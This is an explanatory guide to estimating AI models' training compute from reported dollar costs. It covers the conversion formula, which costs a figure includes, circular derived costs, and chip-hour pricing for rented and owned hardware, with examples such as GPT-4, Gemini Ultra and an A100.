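# Converting Reported Training Costs into Training Compute Estimates

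## How a dollar figure can reveal training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Totals for large models have more than twenty digits, so people write them in shorthand, where 4e25 means 4 followed by 25 zeros. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 4e25 FLOP.

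A developer with the training logs can calculate a model's training compute with a few multiplications. Outsiders have to infer it, and for many leading models the best public evidence is a dollar figure, such as an executive's remark about what a run cost or a line in a company's accounts. Outsiders can estimate FLOP from such figures because computing time has a price and every chip has a known top speed.

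### Why the number matters, and who withholds it

Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws", so analysts track training compute as a rough measure of capability. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. The paper's median forecast is over 200 such models by the start of 2030.

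Erben and colleagues list four reasons for regulators to use training compute: it tracks capability, developers can calculate it before they release a model, third parties can potentially verify it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with the money a developer spends, so rules based on it target the richest companies. Converting cost to compute uses this last relationship in reverse. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

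Training compute is a less reliable measure of a model's ability than it used to be. Better algorithms now achieve the same ability with less compute, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get part of their performance from compute used while answering, which training totals leave out. Erben and colleagues still think it is the best measure available before deployment, but they would use it to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time rather than to mark a fixed level of ability.

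Meanwhile, the leading American developers have stopped disclosing training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI released with the model in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding them. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, mainly cited competition and said safety would become a reason for secrecy as models grew more capable.

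Other developers have also become less open. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, and direct reports of training compute for US models have largely stopped in recent years. The average score on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers' openness each year, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies were most opaque about.

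Spending becomes public more often than technical details, at least in aggregate. A November 2026 data insight in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. This total covers the whole company and is far from the cost of a single model, but it is useful when the technical record contains no figures.

### The formula

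A chip here is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A chip-hour is one chip in use, or reserved, for one hour. Peak performance is the maker's figure for the most FLOP per second a chip can perform in a given number format (the number of bits that represent each number). Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, counting only the operations the model requires. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The final training run is the one that produces the released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts.

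With these terms the conversion is one line:

FLOP = (dollars × share spent on the final run's computing ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

or, in symbols:

C = (D × s ÷ p) × 3,600 × H × U

The bracketed term converts dollars into chip-hours. Multiplying by 3,600 converts chip-hours into chip-seconds, to match peak performance, which chipmakers quote per second. Multiplying by peak performance gives the FLOP that the chips could have performed in that time, and multiplying by utilization reduces this to the FLOP that the run needed.

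Take an invented case, a company that spent $10 million on a final training run and nothing else.

| Symbol | Quantity | Value in the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Reported cost | $10 million |
| s | Share spent on the final run's computing | 1 (all of it) |
| p | Price per chip-hour | $2 |
| H | Peak performance of an Nvidia H100 | 9.89e14 FLOP per second |
| U | Utilization | 0.35 |

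At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million rents 5 million chip-hours, or 1.8e10 chip-seconds. Running at the H100's peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, the chips would perform 1.78e25 FLOP. At 35% utilization, the run would use about 6.2e24 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) uses the same H100 speed in a worked example in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. The price and utilization are illustrative.

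The dollar figure does not determine how many chips ran or for how long. Five million chip-hours could mean 5,000 chips running for six weeks or 20,000 chips for ten and a half days. Total training compute is the same either way, provided the larger cluster achieves the same utilization.

Dividing the estimated compute by the cost gives about 6.2e17 FLOP per dollar, a rate that converts any other sum spent on the same terms into compute. At this rate, a run costing about $16 million would reach the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

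Because the formula is a product, an error in any factor carries through to the estimate, and several errors multiply. If half of the $10 million went to salaries and earlier experiments, the estimate drops to 3.1e24. If the company also paid $4 per chip-hour, the estimate drops to 1.6e24, a quarter of the original, even though the reported $10 million is accurate.

Counting conventions can cause similar errors when someone compares the result with a published total. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some papers count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two FLOP, as chip specifications usually do, so a total from a paper that counts it as one needs doubling first. Number formats need no such adjustment. An 8-bit operation is less precise than a 32-bit one, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*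 (the documentation for its database) and the European Commission both give every operation the same weight.

The definition of "training" also varies. Epoch AI usually counts the FLOP used to train the final version of a system. For its 1e25 threshold, the Commission counts more, including the computation used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes exploratory research and failed experiments. A company's invoices match neither definition, so the share s needs separate evidence.

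### How it compares with other methods

If a developer has published its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise, it has two main methods and prefers the one based on counting operations.

For a language model the count is short. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each active parameter costs about two FLOP per token in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six FLOP in all, and so:

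training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

"Active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token. The formula ignores some of the work that depends on the length of the text, but this lowers the estimate only slightly. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8e25 from the short formula and 4.06e25 from a detailed calculation.

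Epoch AI's other main method multiplies the chip-time by the chip's peak performance in the number format used, then by the utilization rate. Its example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that training the largest version took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and a 16-bit format, which gives the V100 a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP per second, and estimated 8.1e21 FLOP. It ranks this method below counting because developers seldom report utilization, so the estimator has to assume a value.

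When the details are public, the two methods give similar estimates. Epoch AI's database has both for Llama 2 70B. Training took 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips at 40% utilization, which gives 7.7e23 FLOP, while 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens give 8.4e23, about 9% more. Erben and colleagues report that even with some guesswork, the methods typically agree to within a factor of two.

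If the details are too scarce for either method, Epoch AI may use benchmark scores instead. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. Epoch AI's documentation lists no separate method for estimating compute from cost.

A cost conversion is the hardware method with chip-time estimated from a dollar figure. The European Commission writes the hardware method as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds that they ran, H is peak performance per chip, and U is utilization. A cost conversion replaces the chip-time, N × L, with 3,600 × D × s ÷ p. This leaves the uncertainty in H and U unchanged and adds two more uncertain inputs, price and scope (the set of costs that the figure includes). A cost conversion therefore ranks below a hardware estimate from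 reported chip-hours, which ranks a little below a count of operations. The gap between the cost conversion and the hardware estimate is probably the larger of the two, since a wrong guess about scope alone can outweigh the usual disagreement between operation counts and hardware estimates.

Epoch AI's confidence labels give some idea of how large the error can be. An estimate in which only utilization is a guess is still labeled "Confident", which means it has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. An estimate that rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time is typically labeled "Speculative", which means it has the same chance of being within a factor of 31. Epoch AI gives its own GPT-4 estimate this label. A cost conversion could get either label or the one between them, depending on how much is known about the chips and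 the contract behind the figure.

Against benchmark scores the ranking is less clear. The two approaches share almost no inputs, which makes each a useful check on the other.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their architecture. Epoch AI prefers counting operations, mostly because it generally has to work from public information, whereas a regulator can ask for utilization records. The Commission accepts either method as long as the provider judges its estimate accurate to within 30%, but someone with only a dollar figure is unlikely to reach that accuracy. Outsiders also can't rely on providers' filings, since the Commission must keep the data it obtains in supervision confidential.

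Estimating compute from a dollar figure is a weaker method, but it is useful because the information needed for the better ones is often missing. Counting requires parameters and tokens, and the hardware method requires chip-time, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold these details for several of their largest models. Of the 3,731 models in the copy of its database that Epoch AI describes, 1,429 have a value for training compute, 860 for the number of chips, 558 for training time and only 63 for utilization. Many of the models without these values are too small to be worth estimating, but the largest models with undisclosed details have the same gaps.

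Epoch AI's database also has dollar figures for 225 models, but Epoch AI derived them from the hardware, by adding the cost of energy to the part of the chips' value that the run consumed. Converting such a figure back into FLOP only recovers Epoch AI's own assumptions about the hardware and gives no new information about the model.

Converting a dollar figure into compute starts with finding where the figure came from and which costs it covers. The next steps are to find the price per chip-hour, whether the developer rented or owned its chips, and to determine the chip, number format and utilization. The resulting estimate needs a range, and a few models whose cost and compute are both public show how wide it should be.

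## Establishing where a figure comes from and which costs it includes

The share s is harder to find than a chip's speed or a cloud provider's prices, which anyone can look up, because it depends on which costs the speaker included in the figure.

### Questions to ask first

1. Who said it? An executive or a finance department has seen the bills. A cloud company, an analyst or a reporter may only have estimated them.
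2. What was the question? A chief executive who answers a question about one model is describing that model. One who answers a question about where the industry is heading is giving a round number for a trend.
3. Has the run finished? Developers change their plans, and a run still in progress has no final cost.
4. Is the figure a value or a bound? "About", "more than" and "up to" lead to different estimates.
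5. In which accounting sense is it a cost? A company that rents chips pays a price per hour. A company that owns them can spread the purchase over several years and charge each run a part of it, or it can quote the whole purchase price.

Outlets that repeat a cost figure often leave out where it came from and which costs it includes. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* covers a 2024 podcast interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and puts the cost of "current models like ChatGPT-4o" at about $100 million. But in the words it quotes, Amodei says only "Right now, 100 million" and names no model. A compute estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o based on this article would therefore rest on the journalist's interpretation.

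A minimum training cost gives a minimum in FLOP only if it is clear which costs the figure includes. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. If Altman was including salaries and experiments, the compute for the final run could have cost well under $100 million.

Some figures are hypothetical and are not the cost of any actual model. In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach relays an argument by Amodei that begins "Let's say in 2023, you train a model that costs $100 million" and continues with a $1 billion model in 2024 and spending of $10 billion in 2025. Amodei chose these numbers to show how a company can post growing losses while each model earns back twice its cost.

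### Five possible scopes

A "training cost" can mean at least five things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates several of them for GPT-4. It is the usual source for correcting for differences in scope, although newer evidence has made parts of it out of date. The table lists the scopes roughly from smallest to largest.

| Scope | What it includes | Estimate for GPT-4 |
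| --- | --- | --- |
| Final run's computing | Chip time for the run that produced the released model | $40 million on owned hardware (Cottier and colleagues); $78 million at cloud rental prices (Stanford HAI) |
| Final run plus experiments | Also smaller test models, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation | $90 million for owned hardware (Cottier and colleagues) |
| Whole project | Also research staff and data | Roughly $140–190 million, without data |
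| Purchase of the cluster | The up-front price of chips, servers and networking | $800 million (Cottier and colleagues) |
| A company's yearly spending | All models, all staff, and the computing that serves customers | Over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, according to leaks |

The range in the whole-project row comes from dividing $90 million by hardware's share of total development cost, which was 47–64% across the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

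The order is only approximate. GPT-4's cluster cost more to buy than OpenAI reportedly spent on compute and data in all of 2022. That is possible because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for its computing, so the purchase price probably never appeared in OpenAI's accounts.

The highest estimate for this model is twenty times the lowest. Someone who mistook the $800 million for the rental cost of the final run would overestimate the compute about tenfold.

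### Experiments before the final run

Before a final run, a developer trains smaller versions of the model, tries out settings and abandons attempts that fail. Afterwards it fine-tunes and evaluates the result. Cottier and colleagues put the total compute, including the final run, at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. Dividing development compute by this multiplier gives the compute of the final run, so s is about 0.45, with a range of 0.25 to 0.83.

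The evidence for the multiplier is thin. The smaller versions of GPT-3 described in OpenAI's paper took 4.5e22 FLOP, which adds about 14% to the main run. GPT-3's multiplier is therefore at least 1.14, since this figure leaves out failures and every other experiment. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters from a large research collaboration, smaller models used about 63% of the total compute, which implies a multiplier of 2.7. Meta put the total cost of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, at roughly twice that of the largest run.

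The remaining evidence concerns Meta as a whole, where one estimate gives one unit of experimentation for every two of training. That ratio implies a multiplier of 1.5, but the true multiplier is probably higher because "training" in that estimate includes some tuning and retraining.

None of these cases comes near 4, the upper end of the range. Cottier and colleagues chose it because a developer might need several large experiments before the final run. They assumed a log-normal distribution with 1.2 and 4 as the ends of its 90% interval. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(1.2 × 4) ≈ 2.2. The 2.2 therefore comes from the range they chose, although it is close to the BLOOM and OPT figures.

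All three models date from 2020 to 2022, and BLOOM and OPT were research projects rather than commercial products. In later evidence from three companies, final runs made up only 10–23% of development spending, which implies a multiplier of roughly 4 to 10. The 2024 range is probably too low for a recent model.

The introduction estimated 6.2e24 FLOP for an invented $10 million training run. If the $10 million was for development compute, a multiplier of 2.2 lowers the estimate to 2.8e24, and the 2024 range is 1.6e24 to 5.2e24. The newer shares give 6e23 to 1.4e24. Changing only the scope of the cost figure can therefore reduce the estimate to about a tenth of the original.

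### Staff and data

When a figure covers the cost of a whole project, the first step is to subtract staff costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research and development staff made up 29–49% of total development cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, or 19–33% without equity (shares granted to employees). The lower range normally applies to a cash budget, which usually leaves out equity, while the higher range applies to a company's reported expenses if they include it.

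No developer had published its staff costs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated them from author lists. They counted the contributors named in each paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model, with a 90% range of 5% to 80%. For pay, they averaged two public salary sources, one of them covering software engineers at Google. After they added taxes and benefits, their median was $330,000 a year per full-time employee, with a range of $210,000 to $690,000. For GPT-4's 284 listed contributors, the medians give about $19 million a year.

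Every step in estimating staff cost is a guess about people the researchers could not observe. Gemini Ultra, the source of the 49% staff share, had 941 listed contributors. Cottier and colleagues assumed that 428 of them had spent about 1% of their time on the model, and still thought the staff cost might be too high. Gemini's hardware was also unusually cheap for its size because Google makes its own chips, which raises the staff share. The researchers warned against extending the percentages to future models.

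Their method leaves out the costs of operations and data-center staff, buildings, and buying training data. So there is no published percentage for data, and removing staff costs alone will leave some non-computing costs in the figure.

The staff percentages apply to the whole development cost, so the correction first subtracts staff costs, which leaves 51–71% if the figure includes equity, and then divides by the development multiplier. With the 2024 numbers, s is about 0.28, with extremes of 0.13 and 0.59. The hypothetical $10 million would then buy about 1.7e24 FLOP.

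Disputes about what a model cost are often about which costs to include. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) repeats a cost of about $6 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but notes in a footnote that some reports put the development cost much higher once they counted salaries, capital spending and research. DeepSeek had stated that its figure excluded some costs, so both figures can be right. The narrower figure is more useful for estimating the final run's compute.

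### Purchase of the cluster

A company that buys a cluster keeps it after the training run ends, so the run's amortized cost includes only the value the hardware loses during training. The acquisition cost is the full price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition costs were 10 to 100 times as high as amortized costs. For GPT-4, the ratio was 20.

The paper calculates acquisition costs by multiplying the earliest price found for each chip or server by the number of chips, then adding about 23% for the network connecting the servers. Google does not sell its TPUs, so the paper estimates their production cost instead. It gives the results as accurate to within a factor of two for Nvidia chips and a factor of four for TPUs, which makes this one of its better-supported numbers.

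The ratio between the two costs is the weak part, because it depends on when the run started and how long it lasted. Dividing a purchase price by 10 instead of 100 makes the estimate ten times larger. It is better to use the purchase price to work out how many chips the company bought, then combine that number with the length of the run to make an ordinary hardware estimate. If the length of the run is unknown, the purchase price shows what the company could have trained but little about what it did train.

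### A company's yearly spending

*Report on Frontier Model Training* puts GPT-4's cost at half a billion dollars. Its evidence includes the $10 billion OpenAI raised in 2023 and leaks that the company spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained the model. That is about six times Stanford HAI's cloud-price estimate and more than twelve times the amortized estimate by Cottier and colleagues.

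A figure this broad is a poor basis for estimating FLOP, though it suits someone asking how much money a company needs to compete. A year's spending also pays for other models and for answering customers' requests, and money raised may not have been spent yet. Cottier and colleagues offer no correction for such figures, and no fixed percentage could work because companies' businesses differ so much. The figure can support a compute estimate only with separate evidence of how the company divided its spending.

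### Costs that someone calculated from compute

Many published training costs never came from a developer's books. An outsider estimated the FLOP, worked out how many chip-hours that would take and multiplied by a price. In the symbols of the conversion formula:

estimated cost = C × p ÷ (3,600 × H × U)

Converting such a cost back into FLOP only recovers the estimator's assumptions, as does converting the dollar figures in Epoch AI's database. If the result differs from the original C, that is only because the conversion used a different price, chip speed or utilization.

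The best-known example is the $4.6 million estimate for training GPT-3, published in 2020 by Lambda, a company that rents out chips. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (Li, 2020) started from training compute of 3.14e23 FLOP and assumed that Nvidia's V100 chip would run at 2.8e13 FLOP per second. One chip would then need 355 years, which comes to $4.6 million at Lambda's own price of $1.50 per hour. The figure is what a customer would pay at that rate, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

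Dividing $4.6 million by $1.50 per hour gives about 3.1 million chip-hours, which at Li's assumed speed produce 3.1e23 FLOP, the figure Li started with. Using the V100's 16-bit peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s and 30% utilization instead, as Epoch AI did for ImageGPT, gives 4.1e23 FLOP. This second figure is a third higher only because of the assumed speed, so it is not an independent estimate.

Four years later, the calculation was being reported as a cost. Meyer (2024) wrote in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that Lambda had suggested the model "cost over $4.6 million to train".

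Two other published figures for GPT-3 are close to Lambda's, but only one covers the same costs. The 2024 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, gives $4.3 million, also for the final run at cloud prices. Cottier and colleagues give $4 million for hardware, but they count all of the model's development and use the lower cost of owning the chips. Their figure is close to Lambda's by coincidence, because including experiments roughly doubles the figure and switching from rental to ownership roughly halves it.

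The AI Index is probably the most widely quoted source of derived costs. Its 2024 edition estimates $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI produced these figures by multiplying chip-hours by historical rental prices. When a developer doesn't publish chip-hours, Epoch AI could work them out from its own estimate of training compute, so converting the cost back into compute would be circular. If a developer did publish chip-hours, there is no reason to use the cost to estimate compute.

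Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) calculated the costs of 124 systems from their training compute, so converting those costs back into compute would be circular. It divided each system's compute by an assumed FLOP per dollar, using 35% utilization and a two-year working life for every chip. The report acknowledges that its estimate of cost growth is "just a consequence" of two earlier trends, the growth in training compute and the improvement in hardware's FLOP per dollar.

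Treating these estimates as amounts the developer paid can cause large errors. For Gemini Ultra, Stanford HAI estimated $191 million using cloud prices, while Cottier and colleagues calculated $30 million from the estimated cost of Google's own chips. Both figures cover the same final training run, which the 2024 AI Index puts at 5e25 FLOP. Applying a single FLOP-per-dollar rate to both would give compute totals that differ by more than a factor of six.

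Derived costs also tend to be described less precisely when they are repeated. Stanford HAI's *Inside New AI Index*, a summary of the 2024 report, calls the $191 million Gemini's "price tag". Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) republishes Epoch AI's estimates under an accurate title but describes them as "the cost of developing the AI system", which is much broader. A reader who trusted that description would subtract staff and experiment costs that the estimates never included.

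The 2026 AI Index lists no section on training costs in its research chapter, unlike the previous two editions, but the older estimates are still in use. Poleg maintains a chart in *The price of the frontier* that has data up to July 2026 and uses only Epoch AI's cost estimates.

A few signs suggest that a cost was derived from a compute estimate. One is a price in constant dollars, such as "2023 US dollars", because executives don't adjust for inflation when they mention a cost. Another is excessive precision, as in the 2024 AI Index, which lists GPT-4's cost as $78,352,034. Nobody outside OpenAI could know that cost to the dollar. A credit to Epoch AI also usually means the cost was derived. In all these cases, it makes sense to look up the original compute estimate.

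### Forecasts of billion-dollar models

Amodei is the usual source for claims about billion-dollar training runs. In August 2023, according to Meyer, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow by 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* reports that in 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein existing models cost around $100 million, "plus or minus factor two or three", and models then in training were closer to $1 billion.

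None of this gives the compute of an existing model. The 2023 remark is a prediction. The $100 million describes a whole group of models, and the margin Amodei gave runs from about $33 million to $300 million. The models in training were unnamed, and nobody outside the companies could tell which ones developers would finish, or at what cost.

His forecast date for the $10 billion model also slipped by a year. Marketing AI Institute summarizes a later set of forecasts, also from 2024, in which he put training runs at about $1 billion at the time, a few billion in 2025 and perhaps above $10 billion in 2026.

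In the same forecasts, he expected companies to have ambitions for $100 billion training clusters by 2027. That figure is a purchase price. Based on the ratios of Cottier and colleagues, a single run on such a cluster might have an amortized cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. The forecast figures mix these two scopes, so they don't form a single rising series.

The mixture also makes it hard to check whether the forecasts came true. On Poleg's chart, the estimated cost of the most expensive run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, still under $1 billion. Those estimates are amortized and in 2023 dollars, and the same run could exceed $1 billion at rental prices or with experiments included. Amodei did not say in these remarks which costs he meant. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he spoke of models that cost "100 million, a billion,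 $10 billion to train, which now we're getting to", a range too wide to convert into a compute estimate.

A cost forecast can still help if it comes with a compute forecast. According to *Report on Frontier Model Training*, Anthropic reportedly told investors that training its next Claude would cost $1 billion and use about as much computation as GPT-4. GPT-4's final run cost an estimated $78 million at cloud prices, so the $1 billion presumably covered far more than one run, or else the budget was very generous. This is a reason not to apply a final-run price to fundraising figures.

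### When to convert

| Wording | Likely scope | Correction | Convert? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The final run cost $X", from the developer, with exclusions stated | Final run's computing | None (s = 1) | Yes |
| "It cost more than $X to train", from an executive | Unclear: the final run, development compute or the whole project | Try each scope and keep all the results | Yes, as a wide range, and not as a minimum in FLOP |
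| "We spent $X on compute to develop it" | Final run plus experiments | Divide by 2.2 (1.2–4), or by 4–10 for recent models | Yes, with the range |
| "The project cost $X", including salaries | Whole project | Remove 29–49% for staff, or 19–33% without equity, then divide as above | Only as a rough estimate |
| "A $X billion cluster" | Purchase of hardware, possibly with buildings | Work out the number of chips | Only if the length of the run is public |
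| "The company spent $X last year" | Yearly spending | No standard correction | No, unless the accounts separate out training |
| "Estimated cost", in constant dollars or credited to Epoch AI | Usually the final run | Look up the compute estimate behind it | No, because it is circular |
| "Models will soon cost $X", or "models in training now" | Undefined | None | No |
| "Let's say a model costs $X" | None | None | No |

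## Finding the price paid per chip-hour: rental and ownership

Once the scope of a figure is clear, the next step is to find p, the price per chip-hour. This should be what a chip-hour cost the speaker's own company when the run took place. If the company rented its chips, p is the rate in its contract. If it owned them, an estimator has to work out an hourly cost from the purchase price. Using the wrong kind of price, or a price from the wrong year, can change the estimate several-fold.

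### Four kinds of price

Cloud providers post list prices for customers who rent by the hour without a commitment. These prices are the easiest to find but the least likely to match what an AI developer paid. According to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a vendor's price survey, Google Cloud listed a server with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour in July 2026, or about $11.06 per chip-hour. Some marketplaces and small clouds rented out the same chip for $1.38 an hour.

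Providers also offer lower rates to customers who reserve or prepay, often for one or three years. A third kind of price is negotiated privately, and these deals account for most of the money spent in the market. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of chip time, reports that AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year deals, which often cover tens of thousands of chips. Buyers and sellers seldom publish negotiated rates, and posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved.

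The fourth kind is the cost of ownership, which an estimator has to calculate.

Cottier and colleagues had to choose a rental price for dozens of models without seeing the developers' contracts. They collected 90 cloud prices from 2015 to 2023 and matched each model with its most likely provider, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. They guessed when the developer obtained its chips by subtracting the training time plus two months from the publication date. Then they used the price nearest to that date, defaulting to the rate for a three-year commitment.

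They chose that default because a few custom quotes they requested from cloud providers showed that real prices could be far below the listed ones. They judged the three-year price to be the closest, on average, to what a provider would quote a developer, even for a shorter rental. A few unpublished quotes are thin evidence, but the default is still better than the list price for runs of that period. Their totals at these rental prices were, on average, about twice their totals for owned hardware.

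### Deriving the hourly cost of an owned chip

For an owner, the cost of a run is the hardware's amortized cost plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues convert chip-hours to dollars in four steps, and a fifth step converts dollars back to chip-hours.

1. Find the acquisition cost per chip, A. Multiply the price of the chip by a server factor and a network factor. The server factor covers the other processors, the memory, the wiring inside the server and the maker's markup. Cottier and colleagues found it by comparing the price of Nvidia's eight-chip servers with the price of eight separate chips, which gave 1.66 for the A100 and an average of 1.64 across three chips. The network factor is 1.23, because they assumed that 19% of a cluster's cost goes to connecting the servers, and 1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23.

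2. Reduce A to the hardware's value when training starts, V. Chips lose value because newer ones do the same work for less money. The paper takes the rate from the improvement in GPU performance per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. If t is the number of years between the chip's delivery and the start of training, and r is 0.14:

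   V = A ÷ 10^(r × t)

3. Find the value lost per hour. Multiplying r by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.303) turns it into a continuous rate of 0.322 per year, and a year has 8,760 hours:

   hourly loss = V × r × ln 10 ÷ 8,760

4. Add energy, e. This is the electricity price, times the server's rated power per chip, times the share of that power the server actually draws, times an overhead for cooling and power distribution. The paper uses an average draw of 75% for GPUs and an overhead of 1.1 for the largest data center operators.

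5. Divide the dollars by the total. With D and s as before:

   p = V × r × ln 10 ÷ 8,760 + e

   chip-hours = D × s ÷ p

The third step treats value as falling in a straight line over the run, although it actually falls along a curve. For a year-long run, this gives a loss of 32% instead of 28%. Most runs last weeks or months, so the error is only a few percent.

### An A100 in mid-2022

Nvidia's A100 went on sale in May 2020 for about $15,000. Multiplying by 1.66 for the server and 1.23 for the network gives an acquisition cost of about $30,600.

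Cottier and colleagues assume that buyers received GPUs 90 days after release, which for the A100 means August 2020. A run that started in May 2022 therefore used 1.75-year-old hardware. Over that time the value falls by a factor of 10^(0.14 × 1.75) ≈ 1.76, to about $17,400. Multiplying by 0.322 gives a loss of about $5,600 a year, or $0.64 an hour.

An A100 server draws up to about 0.8 kilowatts per chip, and American industrial customers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2022. At 75% of that maximum draw and with an overhead factor of 1.1, electricity adds about 5 cents per chip-hour, for a total of about $0.70.

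The paper's estimates for BLOOM, the open model from the previous section, allow a check. BLOOM trained on A100s in 2022 and used about 1.16 million chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues put its amortized cost at $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another, or $0.69 to $0.78 per chip-hour. Their rental estimate is $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour.

The value of $17,400 is a modeled figure, and actual prices fell more slowly. The paper's price table lists the A100 at $12,500 in 2022, down 17% from 2020, while the formula implies a 43% drop by the middle of that year. Starting from the 2022 price, with the same server and network factors, raises the hourly loss from $0.64 to about $0.94. But if the chip also keeps losing value at the slower observed rate, the loss is only about $0.27 an hour. The modeled rate lies between these two figures and is reasonable for an estimate, but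 a company's accountants would have calculated it differently.

The choice of r has a fairly small effect on the cost estimate. Performance per dollar may have improved by 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. Cottier and colleagues tested both ends of this range and found that the lower rate cut their cost estimates by 15% on average, while the upper rate raised them by 10%. An extreme rate of 0.3 raised them by 30%. Faster depreciation leaves the hardware worth less when the run starts, but the run then uses up a larger share of the remaining value, so the two effects partly cancel. For the A100 in mid-2022, rates of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.3 give hourly losses of $0.54, $0.70 and $0.72.

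With brand-new chips the first effect disappears, and the hourly loss rises in proportion to r. This matters for the largest runs, which often use the newest chips. A new A100 would have lost about $1.13 an hour at r = 0.14, and more than twice that at r = 0.3.

The chip's price is a larger source of error, uncertain by a factor of two. Cottier and colleagues give their amortized cost estimates a wider margin, a factor of three or four, but much of that comes from uncertainty about the number of chip-hours. That part doesn't apply when converting dollars to compute, because the number of chip-hours is a result of the conversion.

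### Depreciation in company accounts

Companies usually use straight-line depreciation for servers, which spreads the purchase price evenly over the years they expect to use the hardware, often five or six. The A100's $30,600 comes to $0.70 an hour over five years and $0.58 over six, or about $0.75 and $0.64 with electricity.

| A100 in mid-2022 | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours from $10 million |
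| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-year cloud commitment, as implied for BLOOM | $1.71 | 5.8 million |
| Straight line over five years, with energy | $0.75 | 13.3 million |
| Value lost at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, with energy | $0.70 | 14.3 million |
| Straight line over six years, with energy | $0.64 | 15.6 million |

The three ownership rates are close here only because of the hardware's age. A straight-line charge stays the same every year until it drops to zero, while the loss from the curve starts high and falls. For a new A100, the curve's loss is 60% higher than the five-year straight-line charge. The two are equal after about a year and a half, and then the curve's loss is lower.

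Investors disagree about whether six years is a realistic depreciation period for AI chips. Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that technology companies were inflating their profits by depreciating the chips over too long a period. So far in 2026, the market has not supported his view. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices were 9% to 143% above a six-year straight-line schedule for every Nvidia chip it tracked, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

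An estimator working from a company's accounts needs the depreciation schedule the company used, not the chips' actual useful life. If the company charged its runs on a six-year schedule, dividing the reported cost by the six-year hourly rate recovers the chip-hours, even if the chips become worthless after three years. Listed companies normally state their schedules in their annual reports. An executive's remark comes with no stated schedule, so it's better to try several.

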